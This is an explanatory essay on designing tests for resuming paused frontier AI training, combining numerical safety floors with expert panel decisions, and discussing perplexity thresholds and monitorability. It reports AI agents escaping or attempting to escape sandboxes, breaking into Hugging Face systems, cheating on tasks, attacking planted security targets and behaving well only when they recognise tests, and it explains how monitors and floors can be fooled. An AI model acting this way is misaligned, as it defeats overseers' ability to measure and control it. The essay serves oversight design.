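# Hybrid tests for resuming frontier AI training: numerical floors combined with expert determinations

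## Why the end of an AI training pause needs a test

A *resumption test* is the set of conditions that must hold before AI developers may restart training that they, a government or a treaty body have paused. It settles in advance what the person or body ending the pause must be able to show. A *hybrid test* requires both that measured results clear a numerical floor and that named experts decide, on the record, that restarting is acceptably safe.

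No international pause on AI training is in force, so nobody has yet had to end one. The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a November 2026 article in Nautilus. Six governments and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", but neither the United States nor China signed it. The commitments listed in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* include independent testing, early warnings and emergency shutdowns, but not a pause on training.

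### What training is, and what a pause stops

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that adjusts them. Developers begin with *pretraining* on very large datasets, then move to *post-training*. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Frontier training is training aimed at the most capable models of the day. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), that total grew by a factor of 1.5 billion over fourteen years for top models. Running a finished model to answer questions is *inference*, and most proposals for a training pause would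 let it continue.

Pauses vary widely in scope. At the broad end, an October 2026 working paper proposes stopping all training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Two of its co-authors told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips capable of such training and make "inference-only" chips instead.

A narrower kind of pause stops only runs above a compute limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would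 cost around a million dollars. Some existing near-frontier models took several times as much computation to train.

Individual companies have also paused training. OpenAI halted frontier training in August 2026 (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026), then halted it again in September and restarted on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic postponed only the pretraining of its next flagship model, from November to January, and kept smaller research runs going. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would extend the delay if he found progress on security unsatisfactory.

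The scope of a pause determines what anyone can measure before training resumes. A company that stops a reinforcement learning run still has the half-trained model and can test how it behaves. An international body that wants to raise a compute limit has no such model, because the limit has prevented anyone from building one. It would have to evaluate smaller models, safety methods and security controls, and infer from them how a larger system would turn out.

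The compute limit, which determines which runs must stop, also differs from any floor in the resumption test. MIRI chose to limit computation because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, whereas a model's capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain them. A floor in a resumption test has to measure something closer to safety.

### Two errors and two demands

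Anyone applying a test has incomplete evidence and will sometimes make a mistake, either restarting training when it is not safe (a *false resumption*) or staying paused when restarting would be safe (a *false hold*).

Scher and colleagues consider false resumption by far the worse error. They worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which might pursue goals its makers never intended and leave nobody able to correct the mistake. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for braking. That argument supports a strict test, but a false hold also does harm. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty gives up beneficial capabilities, and they estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.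 If a hold continues after rivals resume training, the most capable models will come from developers who may have no resumption test, so holding too long can lead to the same danger as resuming too soon.

The test must therefore meet two requirements. The first is *accountability*, meaning that an outsider can tell who decided, on what evidence, and whether they followed the rule. The decision-makers will usually be under commercial or strategic pressure, and an outsider who cannot reconstruct their decision cannot tell whether the restart was sound or just convenient for them. The second is *adaptation*, meaning that the test can respond to evidence that was unavailable when it was written. AI research moves quickly enough that there will be a good deal of such evidence.

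### A number alone, a panel alone

A purely numerical test is good for accountability because anyone with the results can check whether they clear the floor. But the results cover only the dangers somebody thought to measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues make this objection to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which they think cannot deal with unknown failure modes.

Passing a test can also be weaker evidence of safety than it appears, even for a danger that testers had in mind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recounts an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found strategies that worked on all ten.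 The system would have met a floor of "no tester defeats all ten cases" in the first trial and failed it in the second, depending on who did the testing and how many of them there were. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose, while others might try to keep it unsatisfied.

Numerical thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after two years a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit models as capable as those that once needed nine times as much compute. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on algorithms partly to slow this trend. The same problem would affect any floor whose meaning depends on the methods in use when it was written.

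A panel adapts easily because it can notice what the measurements miss, but holding it accountable is harder. Finke considers a council of experts whose approval would relax an international agreement, and discusses what states should ask it. They might request a forecast of the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But a state might be more or less cautious than the council, or give more weight to unemployment than to rogue AI when the council does the opposite. It would then experience the council's verdict as a loss of sovereignty. Outsiders also could not check, at the time of the decision, whether the experts had judged well, because the forecast covers 25 years. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues includes a small panel-only test. A training run that breaches the limits must halt and may resume only with the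 approval of the treaty's technical body, but the draft does not specify any result the run must achieve first.

### The parts of a hybrid test

A company might pause training because its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, sometimes tried to escape the sealed computing environment where it tests them. A *numerical floor* is a measured result that the company must reach before it restarts training. For a harmful behaviour like this one, the floor is actually a maximum rate, such as one escape attempt in a thousand test runs. That rate is an *absolute baseline*, a fixed level. The company could instead use a *relative baseline*, a comparison with something else, such as requiring that the new model attempt escape no more often than its predecessor.

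Floors also differ in how strictly they apply. Nobody can waive a *hard floor* in an individual case. A *soft floor* creates a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion that stands unless someone produces enough evidence against it. Under a soft floor, if the agents exceed the rate, the company presumes that training should stay paused, and experts may depart from that presumption only if they state their reasons.

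The *expert determination* is a formal, recorded decision by named people on whether resuming is acceptably safe. They might base it on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

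Experts can depart from the floors in two directions. An *override to resume* is a decision to restart even though a floor was missed, which only a soft floor allows. An *override to hold* is a decision to stay paused even though the results met every floor. Some designs add a *dual key*, which requires two separate authorities to agree before training restarts. An *amendment* changes a floor for future decisions, whereas an override departs from the floor once and leaves it unchanged.

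Requiring both a numerical floor and an expert determination, rather than either alone, makes it less likely that training resumes with an unsafe model but more likely that a safe model is held back. Suppose, for illustration, that each test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, an unsafe model passes both tests 1% of the time, while a safe model fails at least one of them 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In practice the errors will overlap, because the experts read the same test results that the floor uses, and as the overlap grows both figures move towards 10%. The experts therefore add little unless they also consider evidence that the floor leaves out.

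### Conditions already proposed for ending an agreement

People who want an international halt have suggested conditions for lifting it, but none of these proposals is a worked-out hybrid test. Older treaties offer little to copy. Finke examined eight cases, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria that would end the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal, so they don't help with deciding whether a danger has passed. For example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on "extraordinary events", and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, a withdrawal that many other members do not recognise.

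Finke then graded seven types of condition for relaxing a compute limit. *Accuracy* is whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it. *Sovereignty* concerns how far a state keeps control, including a plausible way out, and *precedent* concerns success in earlier treaties. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These five types bear most directly on a resumption test:

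| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's readiness) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to a later body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

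The remaining types are no condition and a state's right to withdraw after extraordinary events, which Finke grades low on accuracy and verifiability.

These grades are Finke's qualitative judgements, and the reasons behind them matter more than the labels. A date is easy to check, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing a surge. If the test is an absence of incidents, someone who wants the limits to stay can stage them, and a record without incidents under restrictions is little evidence of what would happen without the restrictions. Only progress in preparedness earns a high grade for accuracy, but Finke includes very different things under that heading, from approval by an expert council to measured resistance to misuse and a full account of a model's internal workings. Because one grade covers them all, a reader cannot tell whether the accuracy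 comes from measurement or judgement.

He recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The states would have to accept them, which guards against the organisation being too lax or too strict. If the states could not agree, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre build so far has taken.

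This allows for adaptation, since people would write the conditions after watching the limits operate. But Finke sets no floor and no procedure for the experts, which leaves the hardest part of a hybrid test undone. The end date is also a weakness because, under a literal reading, the limits would lapse if the states agreed on neither conditions nor an extension, and training could then restart with no finding that it was safe.

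Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Its limits would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, though the technical body could adjust them in the meantime, subject to veto by the United States or China. The conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues write that the details "remain open to debate". The research record and the controls could both be measured numerically, but the draft doesn't specify how many years would suffice,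 what failure rate would count as strong control, or who would certify the consensus.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which was released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed safely and under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Both conditions are necessary for lifting the prohibition, but the Statement does not commit to lifting it once they are met.

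Public support is the only condition in these proposals that does not depend on expert judgement, and pollsters could measure it. The institute's own US poll found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but this measures support for waiting. The Statement does not specify what percentage in favour of going ahead would count as strong support, or which public would have to give it.

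## Numerical floors as a necessary condition

Most proposed conditions for ending a pause lack a numerical threshold. A percentage means little until someone decides what testers will measure, how they will measure it and how certain the result must be.

### Building a floor

The company discussed earlier paused training because its agents sometimes tried to escape their sealed testing environment. Turning that worry into a numerical floor requires six decisions.

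1. The company chooses the property. Nobody can measure "safe" directly, so it picks something narrower, such as how often agents act without authorisation. It also has to settle borderline cases. An agent might probe a blocked network connection and then give up, and testers need to know beforehand whether that counts as an escape attempt.
2. It chooses the test, meaning the tasks the agents will attempt and the rules for scoring them. Escaping has to be possible in these tasks and has to help the agent finish them, since an agent with no reason to escape will get a perfect score whatever its tendencies.
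3. It sets the level, which should depend on how heavily the company will use the model. At one escape attempt per 1,000 runs, a million runs would include about 1,000 attempts, and the company's containment would have to stop every one.
4. It sets the confidence required. Testers see only a sample of the model's behaviour, so a dangerous model can pass by luck. At the usual 95%, a model whose true rate is above the level passes no more than 5% of the time.
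5. It decides who runs the test and who scores it. The company's own staff know the system best but gain if it passes. Outside evaluators have less at stake, but they can test only what the company lets them use.
6. It publishes the level and the scoring rules before anyone sees the result.

The last step, setting the floor before testing, is the easiest to skip. If the company learns that its agents tried to escape in 0.8% of runs and then announces a floor of 1%, the floor doesn't constrain it. Unlimited retesting also weakens the floor. An unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing a test once has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts (1 − 0.9^5). The company therefore has to publish in advance how many attempts it will allow itself, and afterwards report all of them.

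### Capability thresholds and safety floors

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a safety test starts to apply, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Crossing it is not a failure, but the developer must then reach a *safety floor*, the required test result. The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty are thresholds that use computation as a proxy for capability. After a pause, a training run that crosses a threshold needs a resumption test, and the floors determine whether it passes.

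A developer who underestimates a model's abilities may never run the safety tests. This can happen innocently, when testers give an agent poor tools or too little time and wrongly conclude that it can't do a task. A developer in a hurry also has a reason not to look hard. To show that a model is below a threshold, the developer should have to show that skilled people tried hard to bring out the ability and failed.

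### What developers could measure

Three properties are reasonable candidates for floors on alignment and *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings. The levels in this table are illustrative, and the last column gives the number of trials needed to support each level with 95% confidence if every trial succeeds.

| Floor | What testers do | Illustrative level | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
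| Unauthorised actions | Give agents tasks in which breaking the rules would help | At most 0.1% of runs | About 3,000 |
| Planted bad behaviour that monitors catch | Make a model misbehave on purpose and count the alarms | At least 99% caught | About 300 |
| Known hidden objectives that auditors find | Train models to pursue a secret aim and ask auditors to discover it | At least 95% found | 59 models |

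The first is the most direct, but the rate can't be calculated from incidents alone. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's September pause followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox. A single escape is consistent with a rate of one in a hundred or one in a million. To estimate the rate, OpenAI would have to report how many comparable runs took place and how many gave the agent an opportunity to escape.

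In the second, a *monitor* is a system, often another AI model, that reads what an agent does and raises an alarm. This floor also needs a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches 100% of bad behaviour. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million actions, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and human reviewers might well stop reading them carefully.

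The hidden-objective floor comes closest to the danger that most worries advocates of a halt, a model with aims its makers never intended. It is also the most expensive to test, because each trial requires a separately trained model. If auditors find the secret aim in ten models out of ten, the result supports only a claim that they would find at least 74% of such aims. Researchers planted these aims, and one that develops by itself during ordinary training could be harder to find. Testing more planted aims would not show whether it is.

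### How much evidence a number needs

The figures in the table come from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 clean trials can establish a failure rate below about 1% but not a tighter bound, and establishing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

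A test that demands a perfect record also holds back many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than a 1% floor requires, passes 300 trials without a failure only 74% of the time (0.999^300), so the company would wrongly stay paused about one time in four. A test with about 775 trials that allows up to three failures supports the same claim of "below 1%", and the same model passes it 99% of the time. A larger test can thus reduce false holds without increasing false resumptions, but this one requires about two and a half times as many trials.

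The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. Testers often write a small number of scenarios and run each many times, and an agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. If 300 runs come from ten scenarios repeated 30 times, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 44 independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 7% instead of 1%. If a rule specifies only "300 clean trials", a developer can meet it by repeating scenarios that are easy to run, so the floor also has to specify the number of distinct scenarios.

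Adding floors makes the test stricter. Suppose a safe model passes each of five independent floors 95% of the time. It then passes all five only 77% of the time (0.95^5). To pass all five 95% of the time, it would have to pass each one 99% of the time, which means more trials for every floor. Each added floor should therefore cover a danger that the existing ones miss, because otherwise it adds false holds and little safety.

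### How floors fail

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs, but recognises 90% of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.1%. Running more trials would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. Testers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real work, or by looking for signs in a model's reasoning that it suspects a test. But Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects models to become more aware of both evaluation and training. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he can see the company's unreleased models.

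Developers can also train towards the test. A floor should encourage a company that wants to restart to fix the measured behaviour, but training on the test tasks, or on close copies of them, can remove the misbehaviour there and leave it intact elsewhere. Training a model until the monitor stops raising alarms is worse, since the model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect. The usual protection is to keep some tasks secret from the people who train the model. Each failed attempt reveals a little about those tasks, which is another reason to limit retests.

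Even an honestly run test can produce very different results depending on how testers score it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating. The estimate is lower if cheating runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes.

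The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest. If a regime had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have decided whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed a safety test. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding a way to cheat is itself an ability that a safety regulator would want to know about. Counting that ability toward a threshold seems more cautious. The regime has to choose its scoring rule before the results arrive and correct any flaws later by amendment.

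### Perplexity as a threshold

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold that does not depend on test tasks at all. Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November, recommends *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining a model repeatedly guesses the next token, assigning a probability to each possibility. To calculate its score, engineers take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, average over the whole text and reverse the sign:

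log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Pachocki also describes the process as training a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space.

He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this one process, and that techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning mainly draw it out. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's published scores come from a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table below adds the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each score implies for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

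| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
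| The range Pachocki expects to matter next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The increases in the score look small compared with the changes in ability, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the upgrade to about 0.76 produced a run of answers, all in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar jump, with a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

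He proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, and monitors read it for signs of trouble.

Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the essay in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that shared standards limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and, used together with other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. They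 say the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on *monitorability*, and accept that applying them will take some judgment. Altman described the plan on X as a high-level idea and added that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

This is close to a hybrid test. Perplexity would be the threshold, a safety floor would be based on monitorability, and somebody's judgment would complete the decision. OpenAI defines monitorability as the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability is measurable in principle, for instance by the share of planted bad behaviour that monitors catch.

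Meeting a monitorability floor would get harder as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examines two indirect indicators of monitorability, which are how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control the reasoning it does write. Models with lower perplexity did better without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the reasoning they wrote. The paper describes both indicators as imperfect, but together they suggest that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A developer approaching the perplexity limit would therefore tend to do worse on the monitorability floor, unless it had found a new way to monitor. Monitorability is a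 sensible choice of floor because it is likely to deteriorate as the danger grows.

### Objections to the proposal

Perplexity avoids the problem that makes compute limits go out of date, because a model trained with better algorithms will tend to have lower perplexity even if its training used no more computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point in support of the essay. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around. Engineers can also calculate it during pretraining, so a developer could stop a run when it reached the limit instead of discovering the breach afterwards.

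However, the scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. If two models predict the same file equally well but one developer's system divides it into 20% more tokens, the same total error is spread over more tokens, and a score of 0.91 becomes 0.76. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between GPT-4 and the model that started solving open mathematics problems. OpenAI staff replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, provided every developer measured the same text.

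Agreeing on that text is harder. Companies train on different mixtures of data, and Pachocki lists comparison across developers first among the measure's weaknesses. Even OpenAI's own series may be less reliable than it looks. The company changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. He would initially accept each company's trend over time, which would show acceleration but could not support a limit common to all of them.

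Pretraining is also only one way developers make models more capable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the gap, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without improving the score. A limit would therefore have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" he mentions, and any of those could bring back the scoring problems that METR met with GPT-5.6 Sol.

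Text is inherently somewhat unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of 0, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence, according to Mint's *Explained*. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability, so later limits would have to be closer together. Error from a small test sample matters most when the limits are close together.

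Developers could also manipulate the score. Companies usually want their models to do well on benchmarks, but a capability threshold gives them a reason to make a model look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be trivial, but he thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. An outside evaluator could counter this by testing the pretrained model on text the developer has never seen, but would need access to the company's unreleased models.

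Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's published scores are not a model for outside verification, because outsiders cannot check the private sample of company code they rest on. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* mentions that Amodei called on the same day for legislation requiring independent testing, a proposal that at least addresses the lack of outside verification.

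The most serious omission for a resumption test is a number. Constantin notes that OpenAI has not set the first limit. Pachocki expects new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, which could serve as a limit, but he does not propose that developers stop there. Monitorability has no number either. Without an agreed detection rate, a developer could announce a "successor to chain-of-thought monitors" and claim to have met the milestone, and nobody could show that it had not.

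Stein-Perlman doubts that any number would be enough, arguing that researchers have no way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is, and are unlikely to find one soon. He also warns that under a limit on finished models, algorithmic progress would accumulate and developers could use it once the limit was relaxed. He prefers caps on computation, along with required delays before developers use new models. Even if he is right about the evidence, a floor can still be useful, because a monitor that misses a tenth of planted sabotage is a sound reason to stay paused, although a perfect score might not prove that restarting was safe.

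## What experts decide once the floors are met

Stein-Perlman's doubt about numbers applies more to passing results than to failing ones. Experts have little to discuss if agents try to escape ten times as often as the floor allows. But if the agents stay within the limit, someone still has to judge whether that justifies a restart, and the measured rate of escape attempts leaves out much of what they need to know.

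### What a pass leaves open

Testers may have measured the wrong thing. OpenAI planted tempting targets among the hardest tasks of a hacking evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. With enough tests, that record would clear almost any floor (by the rule of three, a clean record over 100 tests supports only a rate below 3%). But Astra was highly aware of being tested, sometimes without saying so, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in its successor. A score of zero might mean that Astra leaves such targets alone, or that it recognises the planted ones.

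Evidence on how test awareness distorts results is mixed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking them. But a floor of 0.1% applies to the true rate, which a ranking does not give experts.

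Results may also fail to carry over to a larger run. Suppose agents break rules in 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.45% of test runs as developers double the size of training twice. All three results pass a 1% floor, but the rate grows by half with each doubling. If the trend continued, a run four doublings larger than the last one tested would have a rate of about 2.3%. Experts have to decide whether the trend will continue, and OpenAI warns of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A cautious panel could approve the run in stages and require developers to stop for testing after each doubling. On the same trend, the rate would exceed 1% at the second stop.

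Some risks have no floor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that, until the summer of that year, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every other run that used tools. Its monitors could have met a floor of catching 99% of planted bad behaviour while other agents worked unmonitored. Experts therefore need to ask where each safeguard applies as well as how well it performs.

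Finally, safeguards that each pass their own tests may still fail at the same time. Suppose a sandbox, a network barrier and a monitor each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail at once in one case in a million. If all three rely on a shared service that breaks in one case in a thousand, they fail together about a thousand times as often, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this risk. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems during the August pause, which suggests its engineers were worried about such failures.

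### Rules for making the decision

Good experts can still reach an unaccountable decision if nobody has settled how they should decide. The most important rule is the *burden of proof*, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer bears it, training stays paused until the developer shows that restarting is acceptably safe, whereas if the panel bears it, training restarts unless the experts show a danger. The developer is the more sensible choice because it holds most of the evidence and can produce more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

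After test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It then applied its strictest security to Astra without waiting to establish that the model was that capable.

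The *standard of proof* is how sure the experts must be. It should depend on how much worse one error is than the other. Let *p* be the chance that restarting is unsafe, *R* the cost of a false resumption and *H* the cost of a false hold. Restarting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *R* is less than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that

*p* < *H* / (*R* + *H*)

If resuming dangerous training is 99 times as harmful as needlessly pausing safe training, the experts should approve only when they put the chance of danger below 1%. If it is 999 times as harmful, the limit is 0.1%.

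The ratio of *R* to *H* is a value judgement, which a government or treaty conference can make openly in advance. The experts then only have to estimate *p*. This division partly addresses Finke's worry that a state might be more or less cautious than the council of experts it relies on. Without it, each expert could apply a private ratio when judging what is "acceptably safe". Nobody can estimate *p* precisely for a new kind of system, but an expert who can't honestly put it below the limit knows to vote against resuming.

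A written record should list who made the decision, what evidence they saw (including failed tests), what assumptions they relied on, and what would change their minds. If the record reads "we assume that agents cannot reach the internet" and an agent later does, everyone can see that the approval is no longer justified. The panel can keep security details confidential and publish the rest.

*Dissents* belong in the same document. Readers learn more from a four-to-one vote than from a statement that the panel approved, especially if the dissenter identifies the missing evidence and the majority has to answer. Inside a company, an employee who objects in writing to a profitable restart may worry about their job. An outside panel or protection against retaliation would reduce that worry. Asking every expert for a private estimate of *p* before the discussion would also make it harder for senior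 members to sway the others.

The panel also needs a deadline and a default outcome if it misses that deadline. If training restarts by default, experts can approve it by doing nothing, the same weakness that would let Finke's five-year agreement lapse. If training stays paused by default, a slow panel can impose a false hold without justifying it. The second problem is easier to fix, by requiring the panel to publish its reasons for the delay and a new date.

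OpenAI uses a small version of this rule in its monitoring. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has published no rule for restarting a paused run that specifies as clearly who must prove what, how certain they must be, and what happens when time runs out.

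### The August pause

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored code execution through a more restricted route, then examined each workload, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed more changes.

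For two weeks OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and used smaller training runs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. When it published its account on 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused pending a move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It restarted the largest run on 28 August and announced this on 1 September, when it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

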